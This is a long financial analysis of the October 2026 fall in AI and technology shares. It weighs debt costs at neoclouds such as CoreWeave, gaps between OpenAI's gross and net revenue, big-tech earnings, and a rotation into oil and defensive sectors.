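Guarantees also make chipmakers riskier. If demand for AI weakened enough for OpenAI to miss its rent, Nvidia would have to pay the landlord just as its own chip sales were falling. But Nvidia's market value dropped by $217 billion on 30 October alone, far more than it would lose if it had to pay the entire reduced guarantee.

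### Did the most indebted companies fall most?

If borrowing costs drove the decline, companies with heavy debts should have fallen much further than companies with plenty of cash. That happened on 16 October, when CoreWeave lost 12%, Broadcom 3.6% and the Nasdaq 2.1%. BCA Research, an investment research firm, explained CoreWeave's slide that week by calling the company "a highly indebted play on future data center demand". High inflation figures had led investors to expect interest rates to rise, which was a bigger risk for CoreWeave than for most companies.

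In the same note, BCA described the rest of the technology sector as "considerably less sensitive to interest rates", which counts against using what happened to CoreWeave to explain the fall of the whole Nasdaq.

CoreWeave's shares also swing widely in ordinary times. By the close on 15 October they had fallen more than 15% that week, which KSL called their steepest weekly fall in about two months. They had therefore fallen at least as steeply in a week in August, and the Nasdaq still set a record in October.

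Some very profitable companies also fell sharply. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, lost 11.6% in the six sessions to 14 October, while the Nasdaq lost a little over 3%, Reuters reported. The chipmakers lost more than $1.6 trillion in combined value, about 32 times everything CoreWeave owes, so investors could not have been reacting only to lenders' potential losses on CoreWeave.

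Investors may have sold chip shares because they were looking ahead to lower chip sales. If neoclouds can't borrow cheaply, they will order fewer chips, and Nvidia's profits will suffer even though it has no trouble with its own debts. Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the investment firm Man Group, told The Straits Times the day after the 22 October fall that companies might invest less in AI data centers in 2027 than projected. But investors who expected AI companies to earn too little would also have sold chip shares, so the chipmakers' losses fit both explanations.

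The order of events also gives little support to the debt explanation. Chip shares began falling on 7 October and fell every day for more than a week. The sharp selling of CoreWeave's bonds began on 13 October, after the chip index had fallen four days in a row, so it came too late to have started the decline in chip shares. The bonds had been slipping gradually for several weeks before 13 October, however, and a few investors may have reacted to that.

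### Were lenders really pulling back?

If lenders had pulled back generally, credit spreads would have widened for most companies. But on 4 November the average spread on investment-grade dollar bonds was about 0.04 percentage points below its March peak of 0.93, according to 华尔街见闻. For junk bonds it was about 0.11 points below a peak of 3.35. Lenders had charged companies more for risk in March, seven months before the Nasdaq set its record, than they did after the October decline.

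Junk bond yields reached an 18-month high in mid-October. Spreads had not passed their March peak, so the reason must have been higher yields on government bonds, which raise borrowing costs for everyone. "The cost of borrowing" can therefore mean either interest rates in general or the extra interest lenders charge for risk. Lenders had lost some confidence in CoreWeave and wanted slightly more interest from other AI borrowers, but for most companies borrowing had become more expensive because rates in general had risen.

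Both causes may have hurt CoreWeave on 14 October. Phillips and Peck note that inflation figures that morning pushed up government bond yields, which may have prompted the selling. Yields fell back by the end of the day as nervous investors bought safe government bonds, but CoreWeave's shares still closed down 15.5%. By then investors seem to have been worried mainly about CoreWeave itself.

The debt explanation best fits the falls on 16 and 22 October, when reporters connected the selling with the cost of financing AI and CoreWeave's troubles were recent. It is weakest for 30 October, because Intel and Amazon had published disappointing results the day before. Intel's results are enough to explain a fall in its shares, though new debt may have added to the selling, since the hyperscalers began their $67 billion of bond sales on 29 October.

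Borrowing costs are also hard to separate from revenue. The imaginary neocloud fails at 15% interest only because its chips earn 12.4%. If customers paid more for computing, it could afford the loan. In the week of CoreWeave's slide, the research firm Gartner warned that about 80% of neoclouds could shut down by 2030. Gartner analyst Will Sommer predicted that AI would not bring in enough revenue to make all the planned spending profitable.

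## The view that AI revenue was falling short

Worries about AI debt depend on how much people will pay for AI. On one view, investors sold AI shares in October 2026 because they had begun to expect less revenue. An 8 October report on OpenAI's sales supports this view, as do the quarterly results that Alphabet, Amazon and Intel published at the end of the month.

This view can explain why shares also fell in companies with little debt, including Nvidia, whose customers need growing sales to keep buying more chips. A lower growth rate makes a large difference to revenue within a few years. If AI revenue of $50 billion grows by 60% a year, it reaches $328 billion after four years. At 40% a year it reaches $192 billion, 41% less. An investor could therefore value a chipmaker much lower without believing that demand for AI was falling.

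Much of October's disappointing news, though, concerned accounting, advertising, online shopping and personal computers. AI sales were growing fast, and the big cloud companies sold more computing than analysts had forecast. The clearest sign of weak AI revenue, a stall in OpenAI's sales, became public only in December.

### The 8 October report

On Thursday 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Until then, news organizations had put it at $68 billion to $70 billion.

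The Nasdaq fell 1.25% that day, its worst since mid-August (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). CoreWeave lost about 8%, Oracle 5.5%, Intel 5.3%, AMD and Broadcom about 4% each, and Nvidia 2.9%. Some smaller suppliers fell further, including Applied Optoelectronics, which makes optical parts for data centers and lost 13% (鲍, *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*).

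Many of these companies depend on OpenAI. Oracle has large contracts to supply it with computing power, and Broadcom designs chips with it. AMD has given OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it buys AMD's chips, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期* (2026). If OpenAI earned less than investors had expected, all three might sell less to it.

The timing within the day also suggests that the report contributed to the decline. Share prices had opened lower, but they fell faster after the Financial Times published it. There is no such evidence for most of October's other bad days.

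The index lost about 344 points on Thursday, 8 October, but recovered half of that on Friday. Some chipmakers were also giving up recent gains. Broadcom had risen 9.6% between 2 and 7 October. The index's drop also came before the three losing weeks, so it isn't part of their 7.0% loss. If doubts about OpenAI's revenue drove the later selling, the effect was delayed by more than a week.

### Gross and net revenue

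The two figures for OpenAI's revenue differed because sales through partners were counted differently. A business can often buy access to an AI model from a cloud company, which keeps part of the price and passes the rest to the AI company. The AI company can use the gross method, reporting the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, or the net method, reporting only the amount it receives as revenue.

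Suppose an AI company's customers pay $100 in total, $60 of it directly and $40 through a cloud company that keeps a quarter of what it collects.

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $60 | $60 |
| Sales through the cloud company | $40 | $30 |
| **Reported revenue** | **$100** | **$90** |
| Cloud company's cut, as an expense | $10 | none |
| Left to pay the AI company's other costs | $90 | $90 |

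The choice changes reported revenue by $10 but does not affect the company's wealth. US accounting rules allow both methods. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, consulted the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who said the right method depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. It is unclear who made the calculation. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure at an investor event, but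 鲍 attributes it to OpenAI's investors.

The adjustment is surprisingly large. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what they sell, and in 2025 they handled about half of its sales. If those proportions still held in July 2026, switching to the net method would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue only from $65 billion to about $60 billion. For OpenAI, the same switch removes $20 billion of $70 billion, or 29%. To account for that, OpenAI's partners would have to keep 29% of the price even if they handled every sale, and more than that in practice, because many ChatGPT subscribers pay OpenAI directly. So either OpenAI's partners keep a much bigger share than Anthropic's, or the lower figure leaves out some partner sales altogether, or $70 billion was too high.

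Investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis concluded that they didn't have enough information to do it accurately, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by 华尔街见闻.

### How much of the $20 billion was news?

Both figures were for September 2026. Customers spent the same amount on OpenAI's products under either accounting method, so the gap between $70 billion and $50 billion did not reflect a fall in demand.

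OpenAI's growth also looked about the same by either method. In late September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that annualized revenue was up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. These rates used the higher, gross figures. Using the lower figure, OpenAI told investors that revenue had grown 77% overall and 107% among business customers.

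The 77% and 107% are increases in annualized revenue between the start of July and the end of September. 鲍 mistakenly describes them as growth over a year. Growth of 77% to $50 billion implies a starting point of about $28 billion. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue a year earlier at only about $13 billion, so it had nearly quadrupled over the full year.

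| Date | OpenAI's own method | With partner sales counted in full |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | |
| Start of July | about $28 billion (calculated) | |
| End of July | about $30 billion | about $40 billion |
| September | nearly $50 billion | $68 billion to $70 billion |
| End of November | about $50 billion | |

The table assumes that KSL's figure for the start of the year is net. OpenAI's actual second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion fits the lower series, because four such quarters would total about $27 billion. Wheatley dates the $68 billion to August, but You and Bye put annualized revenue at just over $40 billion late that month, so the higher figure is almost certainly from September.

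Investors did learn from the correction that OpenAI had grown more slowly than the $70 billion figure implied. Compared with January's $20 billion, that figure implied 3.5-fold growth in nine months, but the actual growth was 2.5-fold. That is still extremely fast, but investors may already have priced a company's shares, or those of its suppliers, for the faster pace.

They also learned that OpenAI had less money to spend. The missing $20 billion a year, if customers were paying it, was going to cloud companies. That makes little difference to total demand for AI, but it matters to Oracle, which needs OpenAI to pay for the computing power OpenAI has ordered. OpenAI's reduced ability to pay is a more plausible explanation for the large falls in Oracle and CoreWeave shares than doubts about demand for AI.

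OpenAI expected its actual revenue for 2026 to be lower still, at about $35 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. That is half of the annualized $70 billion it hoped to reach by the end of the year. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran compared focusing on annualized revenue to studying a kindergartner's report card. In his view, people arguing over gross and net revenue are avoiding the question of how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion.

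Uncertainty may have caused part of the damage. Mark Luschini, chief investment strategist at the brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott, said that investing becomes very difficult when such an important company is partly a black box. If a widely quoted number could be off by $20 billion, investors had reason to trust the other numbers less.

### Alphabet's search business

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on the evening of Wednesday 28 October. The next day its shares fell 12.6% in their worst day since they began trading in 2004, and the company lost about $482 billion in market value (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*).

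Investors were reacting mainly to slower growth in Google's search revenue. Revenue from search and related advertising grew 12% to $63.35 billion, while analysts had expected 15% growth. It had grown 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Revenue at Google Cloud, which sells AI computing, grew 103% to $30.71 billion, above the analysts' forecast of $28.8 billion.

Search fell short of expectations by about $1.7 billion, which the cloud business more than offset by coming in $1.9 billion ahead. But search advertising is very profitable and has paid for Alphabet's other projects for two decades. Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, cut his price target for the shares from $430 to $380, citing slower growth in "high-margin search".

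AI may be hurting Google's search business. Google now often answers a question with an AI-written summary above the usual links, or in a chat-like service called AI Mode. Alphabet said searches in AI Mode are on average three times as long as ordinary ones but bring in less money for now, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). This would explain why revenue growth slowed even though the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years. Investors also worried that people would turn to rival chatbots, or let AI agents do their shopping without looking at advertisements.

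The effect of AI summaries on Google's search growth appears small so far. Growth slowed by five percentage points between the second and third quarters. Bank of America's analysts estimated that currency movements accounted for two of those points and comparison with a stronger quarter the year before for another two, which leaves about one point for AI summaries and everything else. The analysts expected the summaries to do more harm outside the United States, where Google was only beginning to put advertisements in them.

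Some evidence from Alphabet supports the idea that AI revenue disappointed. Its cloud revenue beat the published forecasts, but large investors had been hoping for growth of more than 115%, according to Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein. That would have meant revenue of about $32.5 billion, or $1.8 billion more than Google Cloud took in.

Four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), and the Nasdaq was still up for the week. Investors seem to have treated the results mainly as a problem for Alphabet.

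### Amazon and Intel

The broader selling came on Friday 30 October, after Amazon and Intel had reported on Thursday evening.

Amazon's sales were $201.94 billion, just 0.2% below the $202.31 billion that analysts expected. Its older businesses were the weak part. 정 (2026) reports in *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락* that e-commerce sales grew only 2% and that advertising brought in $19.64 billion instead of the expected $20.82 billion. The advertising shortfall was about three times the shortfall in total sales, so combined sales from the rest of the company were higher than expected.

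Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, grew 39.3% to $46 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling up" new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it, and predicted growth of 40% in each of the next two years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy has an incentive to sound confident, but AWS's growth had risen from 37% the quarter before.

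Amazon's shares fell about 7% after the results came out, but were down only 1.4% by Friday's close. Intel's 28.6% fall did much more damage.

Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion and earnings of 25 cents a share, while analysts had expected $17.3 billion and 45 cents, Kiplinger reported. The main reason was a slowdown in Intel's largest market, personal computers. Strong demand for AI hardware had contributed to the slowdown, because data centers were buying so many memory chips that prices had risen sharply for everyone else, including PC makers (Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*).

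| Company | Cloud and AI sales | Older businesses | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Cloud up 103%, above forecasts | Search up 12%, below forecasts | −12.6% on 29 October |
| Amazon | AWS up 39.3%, fastest in nearly five years | E-commerce up 2%, advertising below forecasts | −1.4% on 30 October |
| Intel | | Forecast cut short by weak sales of personal computers | −28.6% on 30 October |

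The results gave investors good reasons to sell Alphabet and Intel. They explain less clearly why Nvidia, which sells the chips that Google and Amazon were installing, fell 4.2%. Some investors may have sold all chip shares without checking which chips were selling badly. Others may have worried about how long companies with slowing core businesses could keep paying for AI.

### Spending ahead of sales

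AI revenue can grow quickly and still fall short of what companies spend to earn it. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, blamed the selling on AI spending and financing costs that raised "concerns over the path to profitability". He added that the latest results showed growth slowing in some hyperscalers' main businesses.

Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier and $1.67 for every dollar of cloud revenue. Its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Amazon kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from the $200 billion it had announced in February and the $128 billion it spent in 2025. The planned spending exceeds AWS's annualized revenue of $184 billion, based on its latest quarter, though it covers robots and satellites as well as AI.

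Amazon's free cash flow also fell quickly. It was minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months ending in June and minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months ending in September.

Slower growth in search or online shopping matters more when a company is spending this much, because profits from those businesses pay for the data centers. Ryan Lee of the investment firm Direxion called Alphabet's results a "bad combination" and argued that its use of cash was hard to justify unless AI earned more or the main business grew enough to compensate. An investor who thought demand for AI was strong could still sell for this reason.

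Google Cloud's profits weaken this argument somewhat. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year. Revenue doubled over the same period, so operating profit roughly tripled, to about $11 billion in the quarter. That figure doesn't yet include most of the cost of the newest data centers, but it shows that customers were paying well above the current cost of serving them.

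### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft's results were harder to reconcile with weak demand. Kiplinger reported that the company's cloud revenue rose and that sales of Azure, which rents out computing power, beat analysts' expectations. Microsoft's shares still fell 1.6% on 30 October, slightly more than Amazon's or Alphabet's.

The three largest cloud companies all reported strong sales of computing power within a few days of each other. A skeptic could reply that some of the buyers were AI companies spending investors' money. Anthropic alone had committed to $518 billion of future spending on cloud services, computing and infrastructure, about eight times its annualized revenue in July. Such sales show that AI companies expect customer demand, which may not exist yet.

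The AI companies' own sales are therefore a better test of demand, and Anthropic's were growing even faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Its annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July, and people familiar with its finances told Reuters that it would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. These are gross figures, but the choice between gross and net accounting changes Anthropic's revenue too little to explain this growth.

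On 26 October Anthropic filed publicly for its stock market listing. Lang and Uberti reported that the filing showed soaring revenue and lifted investors' mood until Alphabet's results spoiled it two days later. The filing was strong evidence against the view that people wouldn't pay for AI, and it came out in the same week as the Nasdaq's largest one-day fall of the month.

In August, You and Bye of the research group Epoch AI had calculated that the two companies' combined annualized revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. OpenAI's later correction would lower the second figure to about $95 billion, so revenue had still roughly tripled in eight months.

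Much of the year's revenue growth had come from coding agents, AI programs that write software with little supervision. You and Bye thought that sales could level off once most of the likely customers had these agents. OpenAI's revenue growth had slowed in a similar way after ChatGPT appeared, from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024.

### OpenAI's revenue stopped growing

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company fell nearly 20% short of its own projections for the quarter.

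In October OpenAI had expected its revenue, counted by its own net method, to reach about $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion in September would have brought it to about $63 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is about 20% less than that. To get from $50 billion to $70 billion, OpenAI would have had to increase its revenue by 40% in December alone.

Annualized revenue had climbed from about $30 billion to nearly $50 billion in August and September, then stopped growing. Unlike the shortfall on 8 October, this one had nothing to do with accounting methods. September may have been an unusually good month, which would have inflated the annualized figure. 鲍 reported that OpenAI had also called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's internal safety standards. This left OpenAI with less to offer new customers that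 autumn.

Neither of these reasons implies that demand for AI in general was weakening, and a loss of customers to Anthropic wouldn't either. If Anthropic's sales also leveled off in October and November, the slowdown that You and Bye described would be a better explanation. If Anthropic stayed on course for $100 billion, OpenAI was probably losing share of a growing market.

News of the stall came out in early December, about five weeks after the 30 October fall, so it can't have caused that selling. But investors who sold in October because they doubted OpenAI's growth were right, even though the $20 billion gap that alarmed them on 8 October was mostly a difference in accounting.

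## The view that oil, interest rates and a shift between sectors explain it

Investors had reasons besides AI to be cautious in October 2026. The United States was at war with Iran, oil cost more than $100 a barrel for much of the month, inflation was well above 3%, and midterm elections were coming on 3 November. On this view, cautious investors sold technology shares because they had become expensive after a large rise, and moved the money into oil, food and medicine companies. They could have done this without changing their minds about AI.

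The shift between sectors was one of the largest in decades. Oil and interest rates are weaker explanations. Government bond yields fell during the decline, and technology shares held up better than most on the day when oil most clearly drove the market.

### Oil, inflation and the Federal Reserve

The war had severely cut the world's oil supply. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from less than $97 a barrel at the start of October to $116.72 on the 23rd, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street loses ground under pressure from rising oil prices* (2026). Expensive oil raises the cost of transport and food as well as fuel. Forecasters expected September inflation of 3.7% on the measure preferred by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose target is 2%. Reports in the week to 16 October showed consumer and wholesale prices both higher than economists had expected, and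 The Straits Times reported that the increases had spread beyond energy.

The Federal Reserve fights inflation by raising interest rates. It raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, to about 3.9%, as reported in Associated Press' *U.S. markets weighed down by extended sell-off in the tech sector* (2026). It left the rate unchanged in late October, although one policymaker, Beth Hammack, dissented. The bank Barclays expected quarter-point rises in both December and January.

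Bond yields had risen well before the Nasdaq fell. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds reached 5.04% on 15 September, the highest since 2007. Xinhua's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) linked the rise to oil, inflation and possible further rate increases. Ruberry's *Bond selloff deepens on oil fears* (2026) attributed a return to those levels at the end of the month to faltering diplomacy between the United States and Iran. On 3 October, investors around the world were "watching and worrying" about what might break, according to MarketWatch's *As Treasury yields touch generational highs, investors brace for the market fallout* (2026). The ten-year yield later passed 5.30%, its highest since 2002.

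Rob Haworth, an investment strategist at US Bank, pointed to oil prices on 16 October, saying that high prices "tend to weigh on the price/earnings multiple of stocks". The multiple is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. If nervous investors will pay only 24 times a company's profit instead of 25, its shares fall 4% even though its profit hasn't changed.

### Why higher rates hit distant profits hardest

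Someone who can earn 5% a year on a safe government bond will pay less for a profit that is far in the future. Investors therefore discount future profits by working out how much money they would need today, growing at the return they require, to have the same sum on the same date. That return is roughly the Treasury yield plus a premium for risk.

Suppose this return rises from 8% to 9%. The table shows what a $100 profit is worth today, depending on when it arrives.

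| When the $100 arrives | Value today at 8% | Value today at 9% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $92.59 | $91.74 | −0.9% |
| In 10 years | $46.32 | $42.24 | −8.8% |
| In 20 years | $21.45 | $17.84 | −16.8% |

Even if forecasts for AI stay the same, a rise in interest rates should hurt an AI company more than a grocery chain. The grocery chain already earns steady profits, while much of the AI company's value lies in profits that investors expect many years from now. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Reaches a 24-Year High Before a $39B Auction* (2026) applied this reasoning to growth stocks on 7 October, the day after the Nasdaq's record.

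### The shift out of technology

In the week to 16 October the Nasdaq fell 4.5% while the Dow rose 0.7%. That was the widest weekly gap between the two since July 2002, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.48% as Dow Rises 0.68%, Widest Weekly Gap* (2026).

Sterling (2026), in *The AI Builders Sank. Oil, Pills and Groceries Rallied*, compared funds that each hold the shares of one sector or industry.

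| Fund | Week to 16 October |
|---|---|
| Consumer staples | +5.0% |
| Energy | +4.9% |
| Health care | +3.5% |
| Utilities | +1.9% |
| Financials | +1.4% |
| Industrials | −0.9% |
| Technology | −7.7% |
| Semiconductors | −10.5% |

Sterling also lists four other sectors. The ten sector funds outside technology gained a simple average of 2.0%, so it was a good week for most kinds of company.

People buy consumer staples, such as food and soap, even in bad times. Investors call companies that sell them defensive, and *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that every defensive sector rose that week. Yardeni attributed the gains in health care to company earnings unrelated to AI. Energy companies benefited directly from expensive oil, and their shares were already up 52.7% for the year, more than twice the gain in technology.

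The gap between the indexes narrowed over the following two weeks.

| Week to | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | −4.5% | −1.9% | +0.7% |
| 23 October | −0.7% | −0.5% | +0.4% |
| 30 October | −2.0% | −0.6% | −0.9% |

Energy shares reached a record on 23 October. A week later, as Intel's shares collapsed, ExxonMobil rose 2.2% and the snack maker Mondelez rose 3.9% after both reported better results than analysts had expected. Kiplinger said investors sought safety that day in energy, consumer staples, health care and Treasury bonds.

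The shift continued into November. Staples, health care and utilities had gained 13% on average since 1 October, while the Nasdaq-100 had lost 13%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley flags the biggest defensive rotation in U.S. equities* (2026). Morgan Stanley called it the largest such shift in 25 years.

In early November, the market strategist Liz Ann Sonders said that "rotation is the new momentum trade". A momentum trade means buying whatever has been rising, so investors were now chasing moves between sectors. Lange (2026), in *Liz Ann Sonders Says "Rotation Is the New Momentum Trade"*, added that "the AI trade is still running" and warned that the new favorites might not be safe, since one popular industrial company had lost nearly 30% in a month.

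An investor could have had good reason to sell technology shares in October without doubting AI. The S&P 500 was up about 12% for the year, but the median company's shares had risen only about 6%, because AI shares had produced most of the index's gain. An investor who began the year with half their money in technology would by then have had more than half in it, and would have had to sell some and buy something else to restore the original balance.

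### What "rotation" leaves out

Money doesn't literally leave a sector when investors rotate, because someone buys every share that another person sells. Prices fall when holders are keener to sell at the old price than others are to buy. Calling the October decline a rotation therefore doesn't identify its cause, since the term applies whether investors were rebalancing or had lost faith in AI.

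The pattern of losses within technology helps distinguish those two motives. Sterling found that in the week to 16 October, the server makers Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell lost 25.0% and 22.9%, about as much as CoreWeave, and the storage maker Seagate lost 18.4%. But Nvidia lost only 6.6%, and the software company Intuit gained 7.4%. Investors who only wanted to own less technology would have had no reason to single out the companies that equip data centers.

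On 14 October Tim Long, an analyst at Barclays, lowered his ratings on the server makers Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. He wrote that share valuations for companies selling hardware to businesses "have run too far", which supports the idea that investors were selling shares that had become expensive. But he also had not yet seen AI meaningfully increase business spending.

Apple did better than its peers in October. Adam Turnquist, the LPL Financial strategist who had blamed AI spending for the selling, said this was because Apple owned fewer costly assets and still generated plenty of cash. Turnquist also thought further weakness would suggest that market leadership "is rotating away from mega-cap stocks". He therefore treated rotation and doubts about AI spending as parts of the same explanation. Yardeni also described a shift between sectors but linked the fall in technology stocks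 to credit worries about AI infrastructure.

### Yields fell while technology shares sank

Shares rose while yields were rising, which is the opposite of what should have happened if rising interest rates had caused the decline. The Nasdaq gained in each of the four weeks to 9 October, while the ten-year yield climbed from about 5% to more than 5.30%. Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026) shows that the S&P 500 set its record on 6 October, when yields were close to their peak. Over the next three weeks, the Nasdaq fell and the yield dropped to 4.93% on 30 October.

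The discounting example shows how badly this fits. If the return investors required had fallen by the same 0.37 percentage points, from 9% to 8.63%, a $100 profit due in 20 years would have become about 7% more valuable. For distant profits to lose value instead, investors must have expected less of them or demanded more compensation for risk, and either would mean that investors had changed their minds about the companies themselves.

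Government bond yields fell on 30 October even though oil rose 2.4%, which would usually push them up. Salina Post attributed the fall to investors buying the bonds for safety. The two-year yield, which closely follows expectations of Federal Reserve policy, fell slightly more than the ten-year yield that day, so a new expectation of higher rates does not explain why traders sold technology stocks.

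The same thing happened on 22 October, when the Nasdaq lost 2.6% and Treasury yields dropped sharply. On 16 October the Nasdaq fell 2.1% even though the ten-year yield was roughly steady. Investors also "liked what they didn't hear" when Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, spoke to the International Monetary Fund that day, according to *The bloodletting in stocks is stanched as investors buy the dip* (Edwards, 2026).

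Other shares sensitive to interest rates also held up. 24/7 Wall St. had named utilities and property companies among the first to suffer when yields rise, but utilities rose 2.0% and real estate 1.2% in the worst week of the Nasdaq's decline, according to Yardeni.

High rates could still have contributed to the fall after a delay. Yields near 5% were high by the standards of the previous two decades, and an investor might have tolerated them in September but not in October. High borrowing costs also threatened companies that needed loans to build data centers. This last argument is sound, but it concerns the cost of building AI, so it can't support the view that the fall had little to do with AI.

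### Did oil move the Nasdaq?

Oil prices rose on all three days that produced the Nasdaq's net loss, so they can at least help explain the timing of the selling. The table also includes 23 October, when rising oil prices dominated the market news.

| Day | Brent crude | Ten-year Treasury yield | Nasdaq | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | up more than 3% | steady, about 5.10% | −2.1% | −0.3% |
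| 22 October | up sharply | down to 4.96% | −2.6% | up less than 0.1% |
| 23 October | +3.1% | up to 4.99% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| 30 October | +2.4% | down to 4.93% | −2.9% | −1.1% |

On 23 October, three out of four stocks in the S&P 500 fell. The machinery maker Caterpillar fell 2.2% and the bank JPMorgan Chase 1.4%. But the S&P 500's technology sector rose 0.35%, and the Nasdaq barely moved. Expensive oil seems to have hurt industrial companies and banks more than it hurt chipmakers.

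Oil prices had also jumped the day before, but most US stocks rose that day while technology stocks fell heavily. Oil had climbed about 20% in little more than three weeks, so it was rising on many days, and the Nasdaq was bound to fall on some of them.

Haworth's argument is strongest for 16 October. Oil rose that day, and investors had reason to reduce risk before a weekend in which the war might escalate. Shares outside technology weakened too, with falling companies outnumbering rising ones by 1.3 to one in the S&P 500.

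The midterm elections may also have made investors cautious, but general caution would not explain why they sold chipmakers and bought oil companies. The Salina Post noted that voters across the parties had become worried about AI. Investors who feared new limits on AI companies would have had a reason to sell shares in them before the vote, but that would also be a worry about AI.

### How much of the fall this view explains

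Oil, inflation, interest rates and elections affect almost every company, so shares outside technology give a rough measure of their effect. The Dow rose 0.2% over the three losing weeks, which suggests there was no broad fall in shares. But the Dow is a crude measure because it covers only 30 companies, weights them by share price and includes Nvidia.

The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, at first did worse than the Dow. It lost 3.0% in the week to 16 October, two thirds of the Nasdaq's percentage loss. Smaller companies often depend on loans whose interest rates adjust quickly, and reports of high inflation came out that week. More than half of the index's loss came on the Friday, when oil jumped. Worries about the economy therefore probably contributed to the Nasdaq's fall that week, even though the Dow rose.

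The Russell 2000 then recovered most of its loss. By the close on 22 October it was 0.8% below its 9 October level, while the Nasdaq was down 5.0%. If smaller companies are a fair guide to the pressures on the whole market, those pressures accounted for about a sixth of the Nasdaq's loss up to that point. Using the Dow instead gives an even smaller share. Oil, interest rates and the elections probably explain at most a fifth of the 7.0% that the Nasdaq lost over the three weeks, or about 1.4 percentage points.

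Rebalancing and better profits in other sectors could explain some of the rest, but nobody can say how much, because price data don't show whether investors sold for those reasons or because they doubted AI. These explanations are most plausible for the first week, just after the record, when staples and health care gained most. They can't explain Intel's collapse on 30 October, or why investors sold server makers much more heavily than Nvidia.

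## Whether falling shares or OpenAI's own finances shrank the round

The Financial Times has reported evidence for both explanations. On 30 October its sources said some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. By December, investors were complaining to the newspaper about OpenAI itself, including its price, its spending and how little it disclosed.

OpenAI's lower valuation and the smaller size of its round probably had different main causes. Anthropic's expected valuation fell even more than OpenAI's in the same weeks, which suggests that investors had become less willing to pay high prices for any AI company. But Anthropic then sold $81 billion of shares during the same downturn, while OpenAI could not find buyers for $20 billion, so that shortfall probably had more to do with OpenAI itself.

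### How falling shares lower a private price

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so investors have to estimate their value, usually starting from the valuations of listed companies. If a listed AI company falls from 20 times its revenue in September to 18 times in October, investors will want to pay about 10% less for a private one too.

Buyers in a late funding round also expect to sell after the company goes public, so they base what they will pay on the price they hope to get then. The table shows the most that a hypothetical investor would pay for OpenAI under different assumptions.

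| Value expected at listing | Wait until listing | Yearly return wanted | Highest price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 trillion | 1 year | 25% | $1.4 trillion |
| $1.56 trillion | 1 year | 25% | $1.25 trillion |
| $1.75 trillion | 1 year | 40% | $1.25 trillion |
| $1.75 trillion | 18 months | 25% | $1.25 trillion |

A lower expected value, a higher required return and a six-month delay can each account for the whole cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, so the size of the cut doesn't show its cause. Either a weak stock market or bad news about OpenAI could make investors expect less from the listing or demand a higher return for the risk.

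Falling share prices can also leave investors with less room to buy shares in private companies. Many pension funds limit these to a fixed percentage of their investments. A fund with a 20% limit might hold $80 billion of listed shares and $20 billion of private ones. If the listed shares lose 10%, the private ones make up 21.7% of the total, so the fund is over its limit and can't buy more. This effect was probably small in October, because the Nasdaq was still up 11.9% for the year on the 22nd, according to ABC News.

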